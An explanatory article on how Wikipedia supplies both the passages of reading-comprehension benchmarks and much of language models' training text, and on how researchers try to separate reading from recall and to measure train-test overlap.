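# Wikipedia in language model training and testing: telling reading comprehension from memorised knowledge

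## Why is it hard to tell whether a model has read a passage?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict words from a large body of text. Researchers often test reading comprehension by giving a model a passage and a question to answer from it. Many of these tests take their passages from Wikipedia, which developers also use to train language models, so a model's training data may already contain the passage or the facts in it. A correct answer gets the same score whether the model used the passage, recalled the fact from training, or guessed.

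A reading comprehension test has a passage, a question and an answer. *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster, 2021) surveyed 60 datasets and found these three parts in all of them. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a large test built on Wikipedia articles. One of its passages, about precipitation, explains that water vapour condenses in the atmosphere and "falls under gravity", and lists the main forms of precipitation, including rain, hail and graupel (soft, icy pellets of snow). One question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". To answer it, a reader might find the words "falls under gravity" and then work out that "under" expresses a cause here and not a place.

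But most adults could answer that question without reading the passage, and so could a model trained on an encyclopedia. Another question on the same passage asks for a main form of precipitation besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail. The answer, "graupel", is a rarer word, so a correct response is better evidence of reading, but only if the model had not already stored the fact. The response alone does not show whether it had.

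Here, "reading" a passage means only that the model's answer depends on what the passage states, and would have been different if the passage had stated something else.

### How facts get into a model

Pretraining is the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict missing or next words in a large body of text. BERT, a model from Google, learns mainly by filling in blanks. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and trained the model to predict each one from the text on both sides of it. In their example, the sentence is "my dog is hairy" and the chosen word is "hairy". The model gets "my dog is" followed by a blank 80% of the time, by a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and by the original word 10% of the time. They didn't always use a blank because the text the model processes later will have none.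 The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable.

BERT was trained to predict hidden words in text that included English Wikipedia, and this can teach a model facts. Predicting a hidden word in "My dog is hairy" teaches it little about the world, but it can reliably predict a hidden year in "Einstein was born in 1879" only if its weights contain some information about Einstein's birth. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2022) points out that the missing word in a fill-in sentence may belong to a stock phrase, complete a generally known fact, or express something that only that one text states. Most newer models learn by predicting the next word instead of a hidden one, but they learn facts in much the same way.

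Researchers call information stored in a model's weights parametric knowledge, after "parameters", another word for weights. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with contextual knowledge, the information a model gets in its input, such as the passage. A reading comprehension test is meant to measure how well a model uses contextual knowledge, but the model can also answer from parametric knowledge.

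It comes along because developers do not start afresh for each task. They take the pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. To prepare BERT for questions about passages, Devlin and colleagues added only two new lists of numbers, a start vector S and an end vector E. BERT represents each token i of the passage as a vector Tᵢ. The product S·Tᵢ measures how well token i would serve as the beginning of the answer, and E·Tⱼ how well token j would serve as its end. The model then picks the stretch of text for which

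S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ

is largest, with j no earlier than i. Fine-tuning adjusts all the old weights along with S and E, but it starts from them, and much of what they store presumably survives.

BERT in this form is an extractive reader, which can answer only by selecting words from the passage, so it cannot answer without one. To measure parametric knowledge by itself, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) therefore used T5 in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. T5 is a generative reader, which writes its answer freely. They gave it questions with no passage and no search, and compared this to a closed-book exam. The method is now normally called closed-book answering.

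A generative reader can ignore the passage, and today's chat models are all generative. An extractive reader has to answer with text from the passage, but it can still use memorised knowledge to choose that text. For example, if the passage contains the word "gravity", a model that already associates falling rain with gravity could pick that word with little use of the sentence around it.

### Routes to a correct answer

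Test designers want the model to take the route through the passage, as in the precipitation example. There are several others.

The most obvious reason is that a model may already know the fact the question asks for. *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a 2026 guide for researchers, notes that popular question sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions include many items that a model can answer by recalling a stored definition or fact. The guide uses "memorisation" only for near-exact reproduction of a sequence of tokens. That definition is too narrow here, because a model that has stored the cause of falling rain in any form can answer a question about it, whether or not it could recite the sentence it learned this from.

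A model may also guess well from cues in the question. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model completes with "Sweden". The model may have stored where Lindgren was born, or only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) compares this to a quiz contestant who correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, then gives Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The second answer suggests that the contestant may have guessed the first from the name too.

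A model trained on thousands of questions from one source can also learn regularities in the dataset that help it answer the rest, for instance that the person a news story mentions most is usually the answer. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) looked for such habits in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* by scrambling the data. In one test, built from news articles, the model had to fill in a missing name from a short list of candidates. It got 67.0% right with the proper questions, and still got 52.2% when they paired the passages with random questions, so that it could not tell what was being asked. The lists held 3.5 candidates on average, so blind guessing would have scored about 30%.

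Some shortcuts use the passage, but only superficially. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) reports how often the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. When it is, the question may require little more than word matching. Testing the model without the passage would not reveal this, because the model needs the passage to match the words.

Finally, a model may recall the test item itself. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) compared the test and training questions of three datasets and found that about 30% of the test questions had a near-duplicate in the training set. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" nearly matched the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie". On Natural Questions, one closed-book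 model gave the reference answer to 67.6% of the test questions that had a near-duplicate, but to only 0.8% of those whose answers did not appear in the training set.

Those researchers deliberately fine-tuned their model on the training questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, acknowledges that pretraining on web text can also bring in test items by accident, because people post datasets online. A model can be exposed to test material in two ways. Text overlap means that the passage behind a test question was in the training data, whether or not the question was, so the model could recall the fact. Question-answer overlap means that the question and its answer, or a close paraphrase of them, were in the training data, so the model can answer without connecting the question to a passage.

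### Available knowledge and used knowledge

A closed-book test, in which a model answers questions without the passage, can show that an answer was available to the model from some other source. It doesn't show how the model answered when it had the passage. The model may still have read the answer there, just as a person who knows the boiling point of water may still read it off a label.

In an invented example, a model takes a test of 100 questions twice. It gets 90 right with the passages and 30 right closed-book. These two scores aren't enough to conclude that the model got 60 answers by reading and remembered the other 30.

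The model got b questions right both with and without the passage, where b is between 20 and 30. It cannot be more than 30, because the model got only 30 questions right in the closed-book run. It cannot be less than 20, because the two runs together produced 90 + 30 = 120 correct answers to 100 questions, so the model must have answered at least 20 questions correctly twice. The model therefore got 90 − b questions right only with the passage, 30 − b right only without it, and b − 20 wrong both times.

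| Invented example, 100 questions | If b = 30 | If b = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 30 | 20 |
| Right only with the passage | 60 | 70 |
| Right only without the passage | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong both times | 10 | 0 |

So the model answered between 60 and 70 questions correctly only when it had the passage. Subtracting one score from the other gives 60 anywhere in that range, because any questions the passage made the model get wrong cancel out some that it helped the model get right (from 60 − 0 to 70 − 10).

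A tester who keeps the results question by question can find b exactly. The bigger problem, which this doesn't solve, is that either the passage or the model's memory could have produced the answers to the 20 to 30 questions that the model got right both times. If memory supplied all of those answers, as few as 60 of the 90 came from the passage, whereas all 90 did if the model read every time.

Even the figure of 60 is uncertain. A model that fails a question closed-book may still hold the fact in its weights but express it in a form that the scoring rejects. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, restricted a model's output to one accepted form of each name, and its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. The passage might also prompt the model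 to recall a fact that the question alone did not, or help it guess by narrowing the options. Some of the 30 closed-book answers may also be guesses. With real models, the doubt can extend to a sizeable share of questions. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), the closed-book answers of three models conflicted with the passage on only 57% to 67% of SQuAD questions.

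Two models could both score 90 and 30, with b = 30, even if one reads every passage and the other answers from memory whenever it can, using the passage only when memory fails. These numbers can't distinguish the two models, but a tester could do so by rewriting the passages behind those 30 shared questions so that each supports a different answer. The model that reads would then give the new answers, while the one that relies on memory would keep giving the old ones.

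Longpre and colleagues made this kind of change to real test passages. One of their questions asks whom the United States fought in the First World War. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout the passage, and the model still answered "Germany". The altered passage no longer contained that answer, so the model must have got it from somewhere else, most likely from training. If the model had answered "Taiwan", it would have been following the altered passage. That would be much more direct evidence than a closed-book score that the model had also relied on the original passage, though not quite proof, because the original passage agreed with the model's memory.

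How much a model relies on memorised knowledge also depends on how the question is phrased, even though the stored fact is presumably available under every phrasing. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements that contradicted what the models had memorised, and found that phrasing alone could change this reliance by up to 80 percentage points.

Memory can also affect a model's performance without supplying the answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the real names, dates and numbers in Wikipedia passages with invented ones and asked nine models matching questions. All nine did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the passage, with drops of up to 15.7% on some types of question. Yet when they failed on an invented passage, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Any help that familiarity gave them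 on the real passages therefore came mostly from something other than recalling a stored answer, and classifying each response as "read" or "recalled" misses that help.

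## Why do so many question-answering datasets draw on Wikipedia?

Wikipedia supplies passages for more English reading comprehension tests than any other source. Dzendzik and colleagues surveyed 60 datasets up to the end of 2020 and found that 23 use Wikipedia, 15 as their only source and 8 in combination with others. The main alternatives are news, books, film scripts, medical texts and exams.

Publishers own the copyright to most news articles, so researchers often can't republish them in a dataset. Rogers and colleagues write that the lack of public-domain news holds back research in this area. The designers of QuAIL, a multiple-choice test, avoided this problem by choosing news under licences that allow copying. A model may also have already learned about the people in news stories, so the designers of the CNN/Daily Mail test replaced the names with codes.

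Old novels are free to copy, yet Rogers and colleagues found surprisingly few tests that use them. They suggest that researchers preferred questions with more obvious practical uses, and that long stories are hard for models to process. A classic novel is also likely to be on many websites, so a model may have trained on it, just as it trained on Wikipedia.

Experts write exam questions, but a dataset builder can collect only as many as already exist. ReClor, which draws on graduate and law school admission tests, has about 6,000 questions, while SQuAD has more than 100,000. RACE has 98,000 from English exams for Chinese students, so size isn't always the obstacle. Rogers and colleagues also warn that the same questions aren't necessarily hard for both people and models.

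### What makes Wikipedia convenient

Wikipedia's text carries a Creative Commons licence. Anyone may copy, edit and republish it if they credit the source and keep the same licence, so a dataset builder can give away the passages along with the questions.

The text is also easy to get. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, publishes complete copies of it, known as dumps or snapshots. For *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017), Chen, Fisch and colleagues downloaded the English snapshot of 21 December 2016 and removed lists, figures and index pages, which left 5,075,182 articles. Anyone who repeats their experiment can start from the same text.

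Those five million articles cover many subjects. Chen and colleagues considered databases of facts, which are easier for a computer to process, but found them too sparse for questions that could be on any topic. They also saw an advantage in using one encyclopedia instead of the whole web. A fact may appear on hundreds of web pages but only once in Wikipedia, so a system has to find and understand that one sentence.

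Wikipedia's prose is fairly clean. Dzendzik and colleagues ran a spelling checker over the datasets and looked at samples of the words it didn't recognise as English. In two Wikipedia datasets, 70–75% of these words were names, and only about 1.5–3% were misspellings or errors in splitting the text into words. In a dataset of Amazon customers' questions, such errors made up 67%. However, *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) reports that the body of an article fails to support about 20% of the claims in its introduction. This matters little in a test of only what a passage states, but more in one that treats Wikipedia as the truth.

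Wikipedia's links between articles help researchers create questions that need two passages to answer. For *HotpotQA* (2018), Yang, Qi and colleagues first gave question writers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but found that most sets had too little in common for a meaningful question. They then used Wikipedia's links to find related pairs. One example question is when Radiohead's singer and songwriter was born. To answer it, a reader has to learn from one article that this is Thom Yorke, and then find his birth date in another.

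Wikipedia also has a companion database, Wikidata, which stores each fact in a structured form, such as a person, the property "sex or gender" and the value "female". A program can turn each entry into a question and pair it with the matching article. WikiReading contains 18.9 million questions made this way, far too many to pay people to write.

Finally, Wikipedia exists in many languages. In *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research*, Johnson and Lescak (2022), of the Wikimedia Foundation, counted over 300 language editions. They caution that the editions aren't translations of one another. Each has its own editors, rules and mix of topics, and software wrote many of the articles in some editions.

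### How researchers built the main datasets

Rajpurkar and colleagues built SQuAD from 536 Wikipedia articles drawn at random from the 10,000 with the highest PageRank, a measure of how many important pages link to a page. They showed paragraphs from these articles to crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and asked for up to five questions on each. The workers had to highlight the answer in the paragraph, so every answer is an unbroken span of its text. The researchers encouraged the workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting on the website.

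Because the question writers had the paragraph in front of them, they could leave out details it made obvious. One SQuAD question asks "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" without naming the university. The question is easy with the passage, but without it even a model that knew of every Shakespeare scholar couldn't tell which one to name.

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem with DrQA, a system that answers questions using all of Wikipedia. Its first part compares the words and word pairs in a question with those in every article, giving more weight to rarer ones, and picks the five best matches. Its second part, a neural network, reads those articles and selects the span of text most likely to be the answer. Chen and colleagues scored DrQA by exact match, the share of answers that equal a reference answer after minor normalisation, such as ignoring capital letters.

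DrQA's reader scored 69.5% on SQuAD when Chen and colleagues gave it the right paragraph, 49.4% when they gave it the right article but not the paragraph, and 27.1% when the system had to search all of Wikipedia. Failed searches explain only some of this drop, since the five articles retrieved contained the text of the answer for 77.8% of the questions. Chen and colleagues attributed much of the drop to the questions, which can be ambiguous without the paragraph. A loss of memorised knowledge can't explain it, because the reader was not a pretrained language model and had little parametric knowledge to begin with.

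Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* (2019) from queries that people had typed into Google because they wanted to know the answer. They took queries of eight words or more that several people had entered within a short time, and kept those with a Wikipedia page among the top five results. They chose Wikipedia because they considered it a very important source of facts and similar in style to other factual writing on the web, though they acknowledged that the choice could introduce biases.

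A paid annotator then judged, before seeing the page, whether the query was a clear factual question. If it was, the annotator looked on the page for a long answer, usually a paragraph, and within it a short answer, such as a name or "yes" or "no". For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the short answer is "jet-black". Annotators found a long answer for 49% of the queries and a short one for 36%.

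People who type a query into a search engine have to say what they are asking about, so these questions usually make sense without the Wikipedia page, though they can still be vague. The query "american comedian on have i got news for you" could fit more than one guest on that programme, and Rogers and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly half of the Natural Questions dataset is ambiguous in some way.

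Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) began *TriviaQA* with 95,956 questions and answers from 14 quiz websites. They then looked for passages by running each question through a search engine and collecting the Wikipedia articles on people and things the question mentioned. They kept any document that contained the answer's exact words.

Such a document doesn't always answer the question. One question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). An article that describes the film without mentioning the campaign would pass the filter. Joshi and colleagues had a person check a sample and found that the Wikipedia documents contained enough information to answer 79.7% of the questions. If a model answers one of the others correctly, the answer probably came from word matching, a guess or memorised knowledge.

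Quiz questions also suit a model that answers from memory, since their writers intended them for people who would have no passage. They often contain more clues than a player needs. One describes a president of the Mormons by the year he took office, the settlement he organised in Utah and his founding of Salt Lake City, though the last clue alone identifies Brigham Young. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) attributes such hints to question writers who already know the answer. It finds a further problem in SQuAD, whose question writers could also see the evidence and so reused many of its words.

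Crowdworkers wrote the 112,779 questions in HotpotQA. They saw two paragraphs and had to write a question that needed both to answer. Some questions follow a link from one article to another, as in the Radiohead example. Others compare two things of the same kind, for instance by asking whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more basketball teams. The answer is usually a span of text, though 6% of answers in a sample were "yes" or "no". The workers also marked the sentences that supported the answer.

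Like SQuAD's writers, these workers had the text in front of them, but Yang and colleagues told them to use complete names, so most of the questions are clear without the paragraphs. Whether a question can stand alone therefore depends on whether it names its subject, which depends on the instructions as well as on what the writer could see. To answer a clear question without its passage, a model must still have learned the fact elsewhere or be able to guess it. Even a model that has learned nothing about basketball has a one in two chance of guessing the answer to the Jordan and Bryant question.

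These datasets use different snapshots of Wikipedia, which makes them hard to compare. An article may have changed or disappeared between two snapshots. In *KILT* (2020), Petroni, Piktus and colleagues therefore matched eleven existing datasets to a single snapshot from 1 August 2019, which contains 5.9 million articles. The eleven include Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, as well as datasets for tasks such as fact-checking and conversation.

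For each item, they searched the current version of the original article for the text most similar to the original evidence. They dropped the item if the similarity was below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This removed 18% of the test items on average, which suggests how quickly Wikipedia changes, though differences in how each team had cleaned up the text may have contributed. A model trained on one snapshot and tested on another may therefore have memorised facts that differ from those in the passage.

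KILT also has a stricter score, which gives credit for an answer only if the system finds a Wikipedia page that supports it. This rules out some lucky guesses, but a system could still produce a memorised answer and then find a page to match.

| Dataset | Who wrote the questions | Did they see the passage? | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | Yes | A span of the paragraph |
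| Natural Questions | Google users | No | A paragraph or similar, and often a short span, "yes" or "no" |
| TriviaQA | Quiz authors | No | A short text, usually a name or term |
| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers | Yes, two paragraphs | A span, "yes" or "no" |
| KILT | The writers for its eleven source datasets | In some datasets | From a single label to a long explanation |

### Famous subjects, short answers and English

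These methods favour well-known subjects. SQuAD's articles come from the most linked-to pages, Natural Questions uses queries that several people typed, and Yang and colleagues hand-picked the linked articles for HotpotQA. Designers often do this to avoid questions nobody would ask. But famous people and places probably appear many times in a model's training data, so the tests lean towards facts the model is likely to have memorised.

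These datasets also favour short factual answers. Names, dates and other numbers make up 52% of the answers in SQuAD. In TriviaQA, Joshi and colleagues found that about 93% of a sample of answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. Roberts and colleagues explain that researchers commonly test systems that aren't given a page on a version of Natural Questions that leaves out every answer longer than five tokens. Across all the datasets in their survey, from Wikipedia and elsewhere, Dzendzik and colleagues found that only 1.5% of questions began with "why". Names and dates are easy to score, but they are also the kind of answer a model can most easily recall or guess. An explanation of why something happened in a particular passage would be harder to produce from memory.

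Most of the datasets are in English. In 2022, Rogers and colleagues found that only a handful of other languages had their own datasets, and that Chinese, Russian and Japanese had the most. Many of the rest relied on translations of English tests such as SQuAD, whose questions reflect what English speakers wanted to know. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) collected 500 questions of local interest in each of 31 languages for *MultiLoKo*, and found that replacing these with questions translated from English could shift the best models' scores by more than 20 points.

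### Wikipedia in the tests of 2025 and 2026

Dzendzik and colleagues advised dataset designers to move away from Wikipedia, partly because so many datasets already used it and partly because models such as BERT had trained on it. Many designers still use it, and the older datasets also remain in use. For example, *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), a study of AI search agents, includes Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA among its tests.

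Some designers now choose Wikipedia for tests of memory because models have trained on it, although that overlap makes reading comprehension tests harder to interpret. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, in which Wikipedia must support every answer. Its designers wanted to ask only about facts that a model had probably seen, so that a wrong answer would point to poor recall rather than a gap in the training data. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives a similar reason for basing WikiProfile on Wikipedia, which supplies the dataset's 2,150 facts, each with ten questions.

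Other new tests generate questions automatically from Wikipedia. *IRB* (2026) starts from sentences with citations and uses the cited documents as evidence. *WildGraphBench* (2026) also starts from such sentences, and instructs a language model to write questions with several identifying details, so that each question can stand alone, unlike many in SQuAD. *WikiVQABench* (2026) combines Wikipedia's pictures and captions with Wikidata to make questions that a model can't answer from the picture alone.

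Because editors keep adding to Wikipedia, it can also supply facts too recent for a model to have memorised. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) describes over 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

Several recent tests avoid Wikipedia altogether. *ResearchQA* (2026) uses 494 scientific papers, and RepLiQA uses documents that people invented for the test. There is reason to check where questions come from even when a test has no fixed source. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that the questions in SimpleQA, a popular fact-recall test from OpenAI, drew on a narrow range of documents because of the question writers' habits.

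*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) uses news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, months after the tested models' training data ended. Half of its 400 questions ask about a fact specific to one article, and the other half ask about the article's general theme. Even some of the specific facts may not be new to a model, since earlier reports could have anticipated the events. Recent text, whether from a newspaper or Wikipedia, also protects a test only until developers train later models on it.

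## How much of the same Wikipedia text do models train on?

Most Wikipedia tests lost that protection long ago. Devlin and colleagues at Google trained BERT on 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words from BooksCorpus, so Wikipedia supplied about 76% of the text. They kept the articles' prose and left out lists, tables and headers. SQuAD's paragraphs come from the same prose.

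As Johnson and Lescak point out, developers almost always include every Wikipedia article in the training data, whatever its subject or quality, while test designers often pick a small number of good or prominent ones. Any article in a test is therefore likely to be in the training data too, if it existed when the developers copied Wikipedia.

BERT also went through this text many times, for about 40 epochs (full passes over the data) by Devlin and colleagues' estimate. BERT predicts only 15% of the tokens on each pass, so it would have predicted each one about six times on average (40 × 0.15). The real number may be lower, because the figure of 40 assumes sequences of 512 tokens, and 90% of the training steps used sequences of 128.

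### Taking Wikipedia out and putting it back

In 2019, OpenAI left Wikipedia out of the training data for GPT-2. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes this dataset, WebText, which was built from web pages that users of Reddit, a discussion site, had linked to and rated well. It contained about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. The researchers removed every Wikipedia page because many tests also use Wikipedia, and the overlap could have complicated their analysis.

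Removing Wikipedia's articles from WebText, GPT-2's training data, did not remove all the facts in them. Without a passage, GPT-2 still answered 4.1% of Natural Questions correctly, and it named Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species*, a fact many other web pages mention. Some of Wikipedia's wording also remained. Radford and colleagues found that WebText contained 2.4% of the eight-word sequences in WikiText-103, a test made from Wikipedia articles, though many matches of this kind are common phrases.

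For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI put Wikipedia back as one of five sources. It contributed 3 billion tokens, against 410 billion from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In proportion to its size, Wikipedia would have made up about 0.6% of the training text. The developers gave it a weight of 3%, because they sampled more often from the sources they considered better. The weight determines how many times a model goes through a source:

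passes = weight × tokens processed in training ÷ tokens in the source

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so these rounded figures give 0.03 × 300 ÷ 3 = 3 passes over Wikipedia. OpenAI's figure is 3.4. The model was trained on less than half of the Common Crawl text.

Wikipedia also influenced which other pages GPT-3 trained on. To filter Common Crawl, the developers trained a program to tell a few trusted collections, including Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages, and kept mostly the pages that resembled those collections. A page that copied or imitated an encyclopedia article may therefore have been more likely to be kept.

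### Copies that nobody added

A large sample of the web contains Wikipedia articles even if no one adds them separately. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, which contains 156 billion tokens filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Wikipedia was among the 25 websites that supplied the most text. Google trained T5, the model that Roberts and colleagues tested closed-book, on C4, so its training data included Wikipedia articles.

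Developers sometimes add a newer copy of Wikipedia to training data that already contains older ones. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a language model for finance. Its training data included C4 and the Pile, another public collection, and both contained old copies of Wikipedia. The developers added the English edition of 1 July 2022, hoping that newer articles would make the model more accurate. This copy made up 3.35% of the training data. A model may therefore train on several versions of the same article.

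### The record for recent models

The most detailed recent records come from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data for its OLMo models. *Dolma* (2024) reports an earlier experiment by the institute that compared small models trained on different mixtures of text. Giving more weight to Wikipedia and academic papers made a model better at predicting scientific writing, which suggests why developers give Wikipedia extra weight.

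OLMo 2 was trained on Wikipedia during both pretraining and mid-training, a shorter, later stage on selected material. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2's developers used the same collection from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, a sister site for textbooks, unchanged in both stages. The collection contains 3.7 billion tokens in 6.17 million documents. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that it makes up 7.11% of the 50-billion-token mid-training mixture, 3.57% of the 100-billion-token mixture and 4.86% of the 300-billion-token mixture, which repeats the collection four times.

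In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data from every stage of training OLMo 2's successor. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-trained them on 100 billion more, chosen partly to improve answers to general knowledge questions. A final stage used long documents. A single copy of OLMo 2's Wikipedia collection would make up only about 0.06% of 5.9 trillion tokens.

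| Model | Wikipedia text | Share of training text | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.5 billion words | About 76% | About 40 |
| GPT-2 | Removed | – | – |
| GPT-3 | 3 billion tokens | 3% | 3.4 |
| OLMo 2, mid-training only | 3.7 billion tokens, including Wikibooks | 3.57% to 7.11% | 1 or 4 |

Wikipedia makes up a smaller share of training data than it used to because developers have added so much other text, not because models see fewer of its articles. OLMo 2's Wikipedia collection contains 3.16 billion words, more than BERT's developers took from the site.

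### Searching for overlap

To check for overlap, developers usually search the training data for sequences of words from the test. Suppose a test passage has 120 words. They convert it to lower case and remove the punctuation, then list every run of, say, 13 consecutive words. The first run covers words 1 to 13, the second words 2 to 14, and so on, which makes 120 − 13 + 1 = 108 runs. Researchers call such a run an n-gram, where n is the number of words. The developers do the same with the training data and look for runs that occur in both.

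The training data contains billions of runs, so the search needs a compact index. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues used a Bloom filter, which always finds a stored run but occasionally gives a false match for one that was never stored. They limited false matches to at most one in 100 million lookups.

The tester also has to decide how much matching text is too much, and the choice can change whether an item is flagged. For GPT-3, OpenAI flagged a test item if a single run of words matched the training data. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two other rules. For PaLM, Google flagged an item if at least 70% of its eight-word runs were in the training data. For Llama 2, Meta calculated the share of an item's tokens that fell within matching runs of more than ten tokens.

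Small edits can hide a copy from a check that looks for shared runs of 13 words. Changing every thirteenth word of a passage leaves no such run intact, even though the two versions still share 12 of every 13 words. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that word matching also misses translations, summaries and paraphrases. This is a serious gap for Wikipedia because other websites restate its facts in different words and some researchers train models on rewritten articles.

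Overlap checks also produce false positives, since a test passage and an unrelated web page may quote the same line from a book or share a stock phrase.

Training data may contain a reading comprehension test's passages, its questions or both, so testers have to search for each separately to tell which kind of overlap they have found. Dodge and colleagues did this for QNLI, a test that uses SQuAD's questions and asks whether a given Wikipedia sentence contains the answer. They found 53.6% of its sentences in C4 word for word, but only 1.8% of its questions. C4 may also contain slightly different versions of some of the other sentences, because editors had three years to revise the articles between SQuAD's publication and the C4 snapshot.

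The two kinds of overlap can coincide in a fact-recall test, because the text that states a fact can also be the test item with its answer. In LAMA, a model fills in the missing word of a factual statement. Dodge and colleagues completed the statements in two parts of the test and found 4.6% and 5.7% of them word for word in C4.

### Is seeing the passage the same as seeing the answer?

OpenAI intended to remove all test material from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, OpenAI measured how much remained and compared the model's scores on questions flagged for possible overlap with its scores on unflagged questions. Three of the tests used Wikipedia passages: SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions whose answers aren't in the passage; QuAC, whose questions form a conversation; and DROP, which often requires counting or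 arithmetic.

| Test | Questions | Flagged | F1 on flagged questions | F1 on unflagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 7,353 | 99% | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 11,873 | 94% | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| DROP | 9,536 | 93% | 37.0 | 29.5 |

GPT-3 did better on flagged than unflagged questions in DROP, as expected if overlap had raised its scores, but it did worse on the flagged questions in QuAC and about the same in SQuAD. These comparisons are weak because so few questions were unflagged, with only 38 in QuAC. The developers suspected that the DROP gap arose because the unflagged questions there were of a different kind.

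They inspected some of the matches by hand. In each one, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. They concluded that the model had gained only background information and could not have memorised the answer to a specific question. For DROP, they added that the model receives the passage during the test anyway, so having seen it before gives it no unfair advantage.

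This is a good reason to doubt that overlap greatly inflated the scores, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 used the passages to answer. A model that trained on a SQuAD passage may be able to answer from memory without having seen the question. The argument is stronger for DROP, where the reader often has to calculate a number.

The number of items flagged also depends heavily on what each test item contains. GPT-3 answered Natural Questions closed-book, so its developers had only short questions to search for, and they flagged just 52 of 3,610. The Wikipedia pages that answer those questions were probably also in the training data. A low rate like this is evidence against overlap with the questions and answers, but almost no evidence about overlap with the Wikipedia text.

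Tests of GPT-2 give a rough estimate of how much it helps a model to have seen a passage in training. Radford and colleagues tested it on CoQA, a set of conversations about passages from several sources. About 15% of the news passages were in WebText, GPT-2's training data, but none of the questions or answers were, because CoQA came out later. GPT-2's F1 score was about 3 points higher on the news passages it had seen, and they estimated that overlap added 0.5 to 1 point to its overall score. Some of the 3-point difference may be because the passages it had seen were easier.

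### Planting test material on purpose

Researchers can avoid that problem by training otherwise identical models with and without the test material. Jiang and colleagues did this with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. For a second version they added the SQuAD passages, and for a third, the passages with their questions and answers. They repeated each run three times.

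The average F1 score on SQuAD was 9.07 for the original model, 9.78 with the passages and 11.45 with the questions and answers as well. The passages alone added 0.71 points, and the full test items added 2.38. This supports the view of GPT-3's developers that seeing a passage is much less of a problem than seeing the questions, though it isn't harmless. However, the original model may already have seen some of the passages, because the Pile includes Wikipedia, and this would make their effect look smaller than it is.

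All three models also did very poorly at reading comprehension. OpenAI's own GPT-2 of the same size, which was trained on far more text but no Wikipedia articles, scored 15.09. Results from models this weak may not apply to current ones.

Scores rose as Jiang and colleagues added more copies of the test to the training data, but began to fall at around ten copies. With 20 copies, some scores were lower than with none. This pattern didn't hold for every dataset.

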